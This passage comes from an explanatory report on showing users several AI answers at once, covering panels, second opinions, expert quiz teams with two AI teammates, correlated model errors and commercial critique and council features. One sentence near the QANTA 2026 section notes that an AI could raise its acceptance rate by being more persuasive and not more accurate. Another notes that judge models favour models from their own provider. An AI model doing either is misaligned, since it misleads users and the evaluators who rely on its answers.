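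| Response to the combined verdict | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| They agreed: followed a right verdict | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| They agreed: overrode a wrong verdict | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| They disagreed: followed a right verdict | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| They disagreed: overrode a wrong verdict | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing agreement made people follow the AI more, even when its advice was wrong. Easier cases can't explain this, because both groups judged cars from the same pool. The participants' reaction was understandable, since agreement usually carries some information and nobody had told them that here it carried none. Still, the result is evidence that visible unanimity can increase overreliance.

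The experiment found no sign that visible disagreement reduces it. One reason may be that the combined verdict seemed to have settled the conflict already, whereas a split panel leaves the user to settle it. The two separate verdicts also came with no explanation of what a conflict meant for the AI's reliability.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* suggests showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, which would avoid the false reassurance. But regular users might learn that no message means the verdicts agreed. If the AI's developer has measured it, a display could instead show how often the AI has been wrong when its verdicts agreed and when they conflicted.

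### Agreement as evidence and as pressure

Psychologists distinguish between informational conformity, in which people take a group's view as evidence of what is true, and normative conformity, in which they go along with the group to fit in or avoid disapproval. In Solomon Asch's experiment, people had to answer an easy visual question after everyone else had given the same wrong answer. On average, they went along with the group in 37% of trials.

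Tsuchiya and Baba found some evidence of both informational and normative conformity. In two of the six groups with panels, people who considered the AI more intelligent switched to the majority more often, which fits informational conformity. In one group, people who felt more pressure from the AI switched more often, which fits normative conformity. One participant wrote, "Repeated similar opinions felt pressuring," while another described simply counting votes.

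These correlations are weak evidence. The researchers tested 18 of them in the main study, so about one would reach statistical significance by chance. Participants also filled in the questionnaire at the end, so those who had often switched might have rated the AI as more intelligent to make sense of their switching. Average ratings of pressure were low (1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6) and about the same for panels as for a single adviser. Giving the advisers faces and names did not significantly change accuracy or reliance, although one might expect it to strengthen normative conformity.

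Social pressure may matter more for opinions than for facts. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five chatbots. The content was the same however many chatbots presented it. People changed their opinions more, and felt more pressure to agree, when several chatbots took part. Five chatbots had no more effect than three, and more people rejected the arguments of five. These issues had no right answer, so participants had less reason to treat agreement as evidence.

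Treating agreement as evidence is reasonable if the advisers reached their answers independently, but users can't easily tell whether they did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared a model from Google with one from the company Writer. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although neither company had announced a connection between the two models. If a panel listed both models as separate advisers, their agreement would provide little more evidence than one model's answer.

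### A second opinion on every question

A simpler display gives the user one main recommendation and a second opinion. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested this in three experiments. Participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right about 15 of them. They saw the AI's verdict before giving any answer of their own.

In the first experiment, with 428 people, three groups also saw another person's verdict on every review. These second opinions came from workers who, judging alone, had agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews. All three kinds made participants accept fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts but also reject more of its right ones. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

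With the second opinions that agreed most often, overreliance fell by 12.0 percentage points and underreliance rose by 6.1. Since the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, users accepted about 3 fewer wrong verdicts and rejected about 4.6 more right ones per 100 reviews. At these rates, showing the second opinion would produce more correct decisions only if the AI were right less than about 66% of the time.

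In Lu and colleagues' study, a second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people rely on the AI less, whether the AI was right or wrong, but one that agreed did not make them rely on it more. Unanimity had a strong effect in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, but their figures cover only people who had already given a different answer and could still be persuaded, whereas most of Lu and colleagues' participants were following the AI anyway.

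Some of the 516 participants in the second experiment were told that the second opinions came from another AI, although the same human workers had written them. The label made no significant difference. People in two of the four groups with second opinions were significantly less accurate than those who saw only the main AI.

### A second opinion on request

If second opinions do harm mainly when the AI is right, users might benefit from asking for one only when in doubt. The third experiment, with 336 people, therefore provided a button for requesting a second opinion. Only 31 people (34%) in the group with high-agreement opinions and 44 (39%) in the group with low-agreement opinions ever clicked it.

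Among everyone who had the button, underreliance rose significantly and overreliance did not fall significantly. The researchers then compared the people who had used the button with similar people in the group that had no access to second opinions.

| Second opinions | Overreliance | Underreliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement with the AI | Fell from 61% to 47% | No significant change | 69% to 73%, not significant |
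| Low agreement with the AI | Fell significantly | Rose significantly | No significant change |

The first row shows the most encouraging result, but it rests on 31 people who chose to ask for a second opinion. The researchers matched them with others by age, education and similar traits, but people who ask for second opinions may still be more careful in other ways. Oddly, underreliance rose in the high-agreement group as a whole but not clearly among those who asked, so the people who never saw a second opinion must have contributed to the increase. The button alone may have led them to think the AI was doubtful, or the groups may have differed by chance.

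High agreement mattered because it implied that the second opinions were more accurate. The group of workers with the highest agreement disagreed with 40% of the AI's wrong verdicts and 18% of its right ones. The group with the lowest agreement disagreed with 73% of the AI's wrong verdicts and 69% of its right ones. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of the reviews, so when the first group disagreed with it, there was a 43% chance that it was wrong. When the second group disagreed, the chance was 26%, barely above the AI's overall error rate. The second group was right only about 42% of the time, less often than someone guessing.

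A second opinion can expose an error only if it sometimes disagrees with the first. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) proposes showing the argument of a second model that disagrees with the first but is similarly accurate. When two equally accurate models disagree on a question with two possible answers, each is right in half of those cases, so the disagreement is a serious warning. This is true however many errors the models share, but the shared errors produce no disagreement and so go unnoticed.

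If users choose when to see a second opinion, they also need to know when to ask for one. In the high-agreement group, those who used the button requested a second opinion on 51% of the reviews that the AI had got wrong and 47% of those it had got right. Across both groups, the tendency to ask more often when the AI was wrong could have been due to chance. Participants spent only about five to eight seconds on each review of nearly 300 words, too little to read it in full, so they had little basis for doubting a verdict. Lu and colleagues suggest that a system could instead use the main model's confidence to decide when to show a second opinion, but it would then show none for errors that the model makes confidently.

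## Expert quiz teams with two AI teammates

Participants in Lu and colleagues' experiment had little basis for doubting the AI. The 23 experienced quiz players in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), who competed in 24 matches with AI teammates, had much more. They accepted most of the right answers the AIs offered and rarely abandoned a right answer of their own. They did much worse when one of the AIs agreed with their mistake.

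### How the matches worked

The game was quiz bowl, a team quiz popular in American schools and universities. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* lists two tournaments, one in person on 14 June 2025 and one online a week later, with prizes of up to $150 for the winning teams. In each match, teams raced to answer 20 questions, and could choose whether to let their AIs buzz in without asking. They also answered 20 three-part bonus questions, which provided 1,440 decisions about AI advice. For each part, a team did the following:

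1. The players conferred and gave a first answer.
2. They saw an answer from each of their two AIs, with a confidence score and an explanation.
3. They gave a final answer, which could be their own, an AI's or a new one.

Teams picked their two AIs from eight that developers had entered in an open competition. For bonus questions, two of the eight used only GPT-4o-mini and another two used only GPT-4o. A team could therefore pick two AIs built on the same model, and their agreement would be weaker evidence that an answer was correct.

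In one case, an AI called Magicarp gave the same answer as the players, with 95% confidence. The other AI, System 1, gave a different answer with 80% confidence. After reading both explanations, one player said, "I trust [System 1's] citation more", because System 1 had based its explanation on the wording of the question. The team switched to System 1's answer, which was right. Going by majority vote or by the higher confidence score would have given the team the wrong answer.

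### What the players added

| Answer | Share right |
|---|---|
| The team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of its two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| At least one of the two AIs | 77.6% |
| At least one of the team and the two AIs | 81.2% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

These figures imply that both AIs were right on 41.2% of decisions, exactly one was right on 36.4%, and neither was right on 22.4%. In only 3.6% of cases did the players have a right answer that neither AI offered. They contributed mainly by choosing well between the AIs. They ended up with a right answer about as often as one was available, probably because they could recognise answers they couldn't recall. The final answers were right slightly more often than the table seems to allow, perhaps because teams sometimes found the right answer in an AI's explanation, or because software graded the AIs' answers more strictly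 than the judges graded the teams'.

By the paper's measures, teams made few mistakes in using the AIs. When their first answer was right, they switched to a wrong one 1.7% of the time. When their first answer was wrong and an AI offered the right one, they failed to adopt the AI's answer 3.9% of the time.

However, the 1.7% excludes wrong AI answers that teams accepted when they had no right answer of their own. In about half of all decisions, a team had no answer or wasn't confident in the one it had. It then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. Teams therefore accepted a wrong AI answer in roughly 13% of all decisions from these cases alone. This made sense in the game, since under the usual rules a wrong answer to a bonus question scores no worse than no answer. But it would be a bad habit for someone asking about a drug dose, where a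 wrong answer can cause harm.

### What teams based their choices on

To find out why teams chose an answer, one of the researchers watched recordings of the tournaments and noted what the players mentioned. The paper reports that teams followed agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of revised answers, and that all of these revisions were correct. Choices based on confidence scores were correct 52.3% of the time. The following counts are derived from an appendix, which gives a slightly different breakdown.

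| Basis for the revised answer | Decisions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Both AIs gave the same answer | 375 | 375 |
| The players' own knowledge | 231 | 210 |
| An AI's explanation | 30 | 25 |
| No clear reason | 22 | 11 |
| An AI's reputation | 13 | 9 |
| Confidence scores | 11 | 6 |

The researchers counted a revision only if the team's first answer or at least one of the AIs' answers was right, so they left out cases where the team was wrong and both AIs gave the same wrong answer. The 100% for agreement therefore means that no team in this set gave up a right answer for a wrong one that the AIs shared. It doesn't mean that the AIs were always right when they agreed.

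The paper doesn't report how often the AIs were right when they agreed, which would be more useful. If they had given the same wrong answer in half the cases where both were wrong, they would have been right about 79% of the time when they agreed.

The first row also includes every case in which a team adopted an answer both AIs gave. Some players may have chosen it because the AIs agreed, while others may have recognised the answer once they saw it.

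Confidence scores were hard to compare because each developer produced them differently, so a score of 95% from one AI could be weaker evidence of a correct answer than 80% from another. The 11 decisions in the last row are too few to show how reliable these choices were.

Explanations persuaded teams partly for the wrong reasons. The researchers tested 57 features of the explanations, one at a time. The presence of quotation marks predicted with 70% accuracy which of two explanations a team would choose, but was only a weak sign that the answer was right. GPT-4o's rating of how well an explanation showed an understanding of the question predicted with 76% accuracy whether the answer was right, but was little help in predicting teams' choices. Citing specific clues from the question was the only feature that ranked high for predicting both correct answers and teams' choices.

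### When an AI backed the team's mistake

Teams switched answers 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same right answer, and 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed, even if one was right. These rates probably include teams that were already right and had no reason to switch, because teams that began wrong failed to accept a right answer the AIs shared in only 3 of 417 cases.

The paper's detailed figures show where teams went wrong.

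| Team's first answer | Support from the AIs | Cases | Mistake | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, though an AI had the right one | One AI agreed with the team | 31 | Kept the wrong answer | 64.5% |
| Wrong, though an AI had the right one | No AI agreed with the team | 967 | Kept the wrong answer | 2.0% |
| Right | At least one AI agreed with the team | 604 | Gave up the right answer | 0.5% |
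| Right | No AI agreed with the team | 62 | Gave up the right answer | 12.9% |

The rates are approximate at best, because the cases add up to 1,664 even though there were only 1,440 decisions and a team can't start both right and wrong.

Teams kept their mistake in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%). That is a small number of cases, but those 20 make up about half of all the times a team missed a right answer from an AI. Teams that had been confident kept their mistake in 17 of 21 cases, compared with 3 of 10 for unsure teams. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias.

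But an unbiased team might have done the same. The figures imply that in at least 183 other cases, one AI agreed with the team, the other disagreed, and the team was right. When the AIs split this way, the team's answer was right about six times as often as the dissenting AI's. If teams had always switched to the dissenting AI's answer, they would have corrected 20 more mistakes but lost about 180 right answers. To do better, they needed a reason to trust the dissenting AI in a particular case, as when the players preferred System 1's citation.

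The paper also states that when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a right answer more than 10% of the time. This conflicts with its other figures. Any such case would have lowered the 100% figure for agreement, and the appendix lists none among the 421 cases in which the team began right and the AIs agreed with each other. The statement probably refers to the 12.9% in the last row, which covers right answers that neither AI supported. In most of the 421 cases, the AIs must also have agreed with the team, so the study has little evidence on whether a shared AI error can lead experts to abandon a right answer.

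Two different wrong answers can also mislead people. QANTA describes a question about capital cities whose answer was Luxembourg City. Teams that had discussed Luxembourg moved towards the AIs' suggestions, which included Bonn and Brussels. On another question, about Bruegel's painting *The Peasant Wedding*, the answer was bowls, but the AIs suggested loaves of bread and pies. In such cases, users who take disagreement to mean that one of the AIs must be right will be choosing between wrong answers.

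### Learning which AI to believe

When the two AIs disagreed, teams got better at choosing the right one over the rounds. Their success rate rose from 27.1%, which is worse than the roughly 50% expected from choosing at random, to 75.0%. Teams without a right answer of their own chose correctly 83.3% of the time over the whole study, which is higher than both figures, so the rise may apply only to the hardest questions, where the researchers found the most improvement.

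Feedback is a likely reason for the improvement. A moderator ruled on answers and kept score during each match, so players could soon compare the result with what each AI had suggested. They received no information about the AIs' past performance, but came to prefer the better ones when picking teammates. At the in-person tournament, the correlation between the AIs' popularity and their bonus scores was 0.74. Online, where players had less opportunity to discuss the AIs informally, the correlation was 0.43 and could have been due to chance.

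Yet players seldom mentioned an AI's reputation when choosing an answer. They may instead have learned to interpret the explanations, or noticed which kinds of question the AIs often got wrong. The improvement could also be due to differences in the questions between rounds, or to stronger teams making more of the later decisions, because the tournaments ended with playoffs.

Jones and colleagues provide better evidence that feedback matters, because their third experiment assigned it at random. In their first two experiments, participants who received feedback and disagreed with a helpful assistant adopted its answer 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. For an unhelpful assistant, the rate fell from 56% to 35%. Without feedback, neither rate showed a clear trend. In the third experiment, people also learned from an AI that gave only its answer, with no discussion.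 After four rounds of feedback, 25% gave up a right answer when a previously helpful AI contradicted it, compared with 6% when the AI had been unhelpful.

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 answers, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, their estimate didn't change.

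Small changes are often all that the evidence justifies, though. The researchers compared the estimates with a standard formula for learning from experience. If someone starts with an estimate *p* that is worth *S* observations, then sees *c* right answers and *f* wrong ones, the new estimate should be

(*Sp* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*).

For example, someone who starts at 80%, with *S* = 10, should move to 82% after one right answer and to 73% after one wrong one. A person who thinks in round numbers might reasonably stay at 80% after the right answer. On average, participants' estimates moved about half as far as the formula recommends, but the estimates that changed moved about 95% of the recommended distance. Biswas and colleagues also found that people were more likely to change their estimate when the result surprised them. They caution that an unchanged estimate doesn't prove that a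 person learned nothing.

Ordinary users rarely get feedback as good as the quiz teams'. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask AI about things they don't know, which makes errors hard to notice. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. A rejected job application may be due to the AI's advice or to many other things, and some questions about history or relationships never get a definite answer. Where a product can check answers, the quiz researchers suggest displaying each AI's record by subject, such as how often it has helped with science questions.

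### How far the results apply

The players were experts who could discuss each answer with their team and were competing for prizes. A lone user with no knowledge of the subject would probably find it much harder to tell which of two AIs was right. The sessions lasted only about two hours, so they don't show whether the players would have stayed skilled or whether success would have made them careless.

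The study was also observational. As with Tsuchiya and Baba's panels, the AIs may have agreed more often on easy questions, where teams might have accepted the answers even without that agreement.

The question writers looked for weaknesses in AI. For example, AIs confidently gave wrong answers such as Liszt and Chopin to a question about the composer Clara Schumann. Even so, only 11% of the bonus questions were clearly harder for the AIs than for the players, while 45% were clearly harder for the players. The teams therefore had many chances to benefit from AI help and some to correct it, but the mix may be very different in ordinary work.

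The models, which included GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were also old by 2026, and current models would know many more of the answers. With two current models, a team would probably see fewer disagreements and have less to add. It would also have more reason to reconsider its answer when one AI disagreed, even if the other AI supported the team.

*QANTA 2026*, an announcement from TRAILS, a research institute based at the University of Maryland, invited students to a new tournament in June 2026 with clues that could include photographs, maps and diagrams. One entrant's paper, *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (2026), lists the measures used to assess the AIs, including how often the human captain accepts an AI's answer. An AI could raise that rate by being right more often or just by being more persuasive,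 although the organisers also measure accuracy and how well the AI's confidence matches its results.

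## Products that critique or compare answers

The quiz teams saw both AIs' answers before committing to their own, but some commercial products show users less. They have a second model check the answer, then show only the corrected version. Others display several models' answers with a summary of where they differ.

Microsoft offers both critique and comparison of answers in Researcher, a tool in Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches the web and a user's work files and writes long reports. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) announced the two features, called Critique and Council, on Microsoft's blog on 30 March.

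### Reviews that the user doesn't see

With Critique, a GPT model from OpenAI researches and drafts a report, and Anthropic's Claude reviews it, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. Claude checks whether the sources are reputable, whether the report fully answers the request and whether a reliable source supports each key claim, then writes an improved version. All of this happens before the user sees a response, according to Axios' *One AI isn't enough anymore* (2026). The user receives one finished report, and Microsoft's descriptions don't mention a list of the reviewer's objections or changes.

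This can make the report more accurate but give the reader less warning of the errors that remain. Suppose a draft contains 100 claims, 10 of them wrong. The reviewer questions 7 of the wrong claims and 5 of the right ones. It corrects 6 of the wrong claims but also makes one right claim wrong by "fixing" a flaw that wasn't there. The final report has 5 errors instead of 10, but it doesn't show where they are. Marking the 12 questioned claims would show the reader where errors are more common, since 2 of the 12 are wrong (17%), compared with 3 of the other 88 (3%).

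Google added a similar check to Jules, its coding agent, in August 2025. Korevec, Hassen and Zhang (2025), in *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally*, describe how it works:

1. The user gives Jules a task, and Jules writes the code.
2. A critic model reviews the code and its description. It might object that the code passes every test but would fail on other inputs.
3. The critic doesn't repair anything itself. Jules revises the code, and the critic can review it again until it has no more objections.
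4. The user receives the code.

All the code Jules delivers has passed the critic's review, so the critic's approval can't help users tell good code from bad. The remaining errors are mostly ones the critic missed or ones Jules introduced while trying to fix a flaw that didn't exist. Korevec and colleagues still advise users to review the code carefully.

Hiding the objections makes sense for users who can't judge them, but a programmer who can test the code loses a useful list of places to check. A product could serve both by hiding the review by default and letting users open it.

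### Reports side by side

Council, which Microsoft also calls Model Council, has GPT and Claude research the same question at the same time and each write a complete report. A third model, the judge, then summarizes where the reports agree, where they differ and what only one of them contains. Microsoft's *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026) calls this summary a "cover letter". If one report put the size of a market at $4 billion and the other at $6 billion, the cover letter should point out the difference, and the reader could compare the sources in the two reports.

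The search company Perplexity launched Model Council on 5 February 2026. The feature sends a question to three models and compares their answers, as Mishra explains in *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust*. Users see where the models agree and differ, and can open each full answer. CIOL presents Model Council as an alternative to switching between models and comparing their answers by hand.

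### Google's drafts and double-check button

Google experimented much earlier with showing several answers. Its chatbot Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in February 2024, wrote several drafts in response to a prompt. Users saw one and could click a button to read the others, although Gizmodo found that the drafts were sometimes very similar.

In April 2023, Google made Bard's drafts more distinct from one another to "expand your creative explorations", according to its *Release updates*. It didn't present the drafts as a warning about errors. Deliberately adding variety makes drafts less useful for spotting possible errors, because the differences between them no longer reflect only the model's uncertainty. In September 2023, Google also began showing some Bard users two drafts side by side and asking which they preferred, to collect feedback.

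In August 2026, after Bard had been renamed Gemini, Google's documentation page *Use Gemini Apps* still described a button for viewing other drafts of the latest response to some prompts. *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps* also explains how to request a new response and switch between versions.

The double-check button, which Google introduced in September 2023, compared statements in an answer with Google Search results. In 2024, Google explained its colours as follows:

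| Highlight | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | Search found content that was probably similar to the statement |
| Orange | Search found content that was probably different, or found nothing relevant |
| None | There was too little information to evaluate the statement, or it wasn't a factual claim |

Orange could therefore mean either a contradiction or a failed search. A true but obscure fact could get the same colour as a false one, and the user had to click to find out why.

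Google seems to have removed Gemini's double-check button. In November 2025, Google still listed a help article called "View related sources & double-check responses". By May 2026, the title no longer mentioned double-checking, and in October the article, Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, covered only links to sources. Google's *Release Notes* for September 2025 to July 2026 do not announce or explain the removal. Users can still open the links, but they have to work out for themselves whether the sources support the answer.

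### How much confidence agreement justifies

Mishra writes that areas of agreement in Perplexity's Model Council "show higher confidence", and Microsoft tells users that comparing reports lets them choose with higher confidence. How much confidence agreement justifies depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models that have error rates of 5% and 10%. If both models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, they must agree whenever both are wrong. The table compares independent errors with two cases in which the better model shares some or all of its 50 errors with the other.

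| | Independent errors | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Both right | 855 | 875 | 900 |
| Models disagree | 140 | 100 | 50 |
| Chance of error where they agree | 0.6% | 2.8% | 5.3% |

A user who relied on the better model alone would get a wrong answer 5% of the time. If the two models' errors are independent, agreement between them cuts that risk almost tenfold. If the other model shares all of the better model's errors, agreement provides no reassurance, and every disagreement casts doubt on a correct answer from the better model.

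The middle column is probably the most realistic. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 between the models' errors, compared with the 0.25 that Gorbett and colleagues measured for open models' written verdicts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula for correlated forecasts in the section on panels, two models with a correlation of 0.39 provide about as much information as 1.4 independent models, and three provide about as much as 1.7.

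Kohli's nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. If nine equally accurate models had made errors independently, they would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. But the figures also imply that the majority was right on only about 63% of the remaining items, so a unanimous answer still deserved more confidence than a split one.

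All nine were wrong on 51 items. The published numbers imply that they gave the same wrong answer on 29 of them, so a display of their answers would have shown no disagreement there. Some of these items may have been ambiguous, since the people often disagreed too.

More recent models also fail on the same problems. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), so any two shown side by side would both have been wrong on those problems. But the models may have given different wrong answers, in which case a user comparing them would still have had reason to doubt them.

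Two models are more likely to share a wrong answer when there are fewer wrong answers to choose from. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, pairs of models that were both wrong on four-option questions chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. In an exploratory test with newer Claude models, Ding also found that GPT and Claude shared wrong answers more often than expected by chance, but the result was clear only for the two smaller model tiers.

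Comparing the three models in Perplexity's version two at a time doesn't show how often all three are wrong together. Suppose each model is wrong on 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and each pair is wrong together on 10. All three could be wrong together on 10 questions, so that the user would see 10 unanimous errors, or on none, so that at least one model would disagree with every error. Chen found that estimates from pairs of models implied that all 67 models would fail together on 2.3% of the mathematics problems, less than half the actual rate. Perplexity would have to test its three models together and repeat the test when it changes them. Mishra reports that the company plans to rotate models according to their performance.

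Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some of the errors two models share without knowing the right answers. The system asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because the claims can't both be true. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true claim. The test finds those 6 shared errors but misses the other 4, because at least one model rejects the true claim and so doesn't contradict itself.

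### When the summary misreports a disagreement

Most people who open two long reports will probably start with the summary, and some will read nothing else. Those readers can miss a disagreement between the reports if the judge model summarizes them inaccurately. It might describe estimates of $4 billion and $6 billion as broadly similar, or attribute a claim to both reports when only one makes it. This false appearance of agreement can reassure readers and increase overreliance.

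The judge can also report a disagreement that doesn't exist, for instance when two reports give different but compatible figures because they use different definitions. In the half-shared case above, the models agree on 900 questions and disagree on 100. If the judge misses 10% of the real disagreements and reports a false one in 5% of the cases where the models agree, its summaries will contain 90 real disagreements and 45 false ones. Readers who check a few of the false ones may stop trusting the rest.

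Omissions are harder to classify. If one report warns of a drug's side effect and the other leaves it out, the second model may have rejected the warning as wrong or never found it. Council's summary lists points that only one report contains, which at least draws attention to the warning. But a reader could mistake it for an extra detail when it is the most important difference between the reports.

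The judge may share mistakes with the models it compares. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* offers related evidence from tests that used one model's answers as the key for marking another's. When the judge had got a question wrong, it marked the same wrong answer as right and the right answer as wrong. As a result, judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from their own provider. Summarizing is a different task because the judge can read both reports, but it might still present a shared mistake as settled and the correct claim as an outlier.

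Users can guard against this by reading the full reports, which both companies make available, but it is unclear how many will. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues described earlier, most participants never opened a source. A summary that quoted the conflicting sentences and linked to them would be easier to check than one that only described the conflict.

### What the companies have measured

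Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks that researchers at Perplexity and elsewhere based on real user requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded the reports against a list of requirements for each task, and Microsoft averaged five runs. Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points (13.88%) higher than Perplexity Deep Research, the best system in the original DRACO paper.

That figure compares two companies' products, so it doesn't measure what the review added. The more relevant comparison is with Researcher using a single model. In gauravanand's post, Critique raised the score for breadth and depth of analysis by 3.33 points, for presentation by 3.04 and for factual accuracy by 2.58. All three gains were statistically significant. But the results don't show how much of the gain came from using a different model, since a second pass by the first model might also have improved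 the draft.

The grader, GPT-5.2, might also reward a mistake it shares with the GPT model that wrote the draft, or penalise Claude for correcting it. The lists of requirements limit this problem because they specify much of what a good report should contain.

These tests measured the quality of finished reports and involved no human readers. A better report should expose readers to fewer errors, but better presentation could make them less likely to notice those that remain. Microsoft published no comparable scores for Council. Korevec and colleagues gave no figures for the Jules critic, and Mishra's account of Perplexity's launch includes none.

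None of these companies appears to have published data on whether users of these features catch more errors, or reject more correct answers, than users who see one ordinary answer. A useful test of Council would give people reports with known errors and compare three displays: one report, two reports, and two reports with a summary. Some summaries should misreport a disagreement to test whether readers notice.

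### Availability and default settings

The following table gives the most recent details for each feature.

| Feature | Who can use it | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | Copilot subscribers in Microsoft's Frontier early-access programme (August 2026) | On, if an administrator has allowed Anthropic's models |
| Microsoft's Model Council | The same | Off; users select it from a menu |
| Perplexity's Model Council | Max subscribers, on the web only (February 2026) | A separate research mode |
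| Jules critic | Jules users (August 2025) | Part of the normal process |
| Gemini drafts | Signed-in users, for some prompts (August 2026) | One draft visible, others behind a button |

The Copilot licence cost $30 per user per month when Microsoft launched the two features. In August, Microsoft still described Model Council as experimental and subject to change. Perplexity planned to extend its version to the cheaper Pro plan and included it in Enterprise Max at no extra cost.

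Critique and the Jules critic run automatically, whereas each company's Model Council runs only when a user selects it. Many users may never do so, since most people who could request a second opinion in Lu and colleagues' experiment never did. Users who trust a wrong answer have little reason to consult a council, unlike those who already doubt it.
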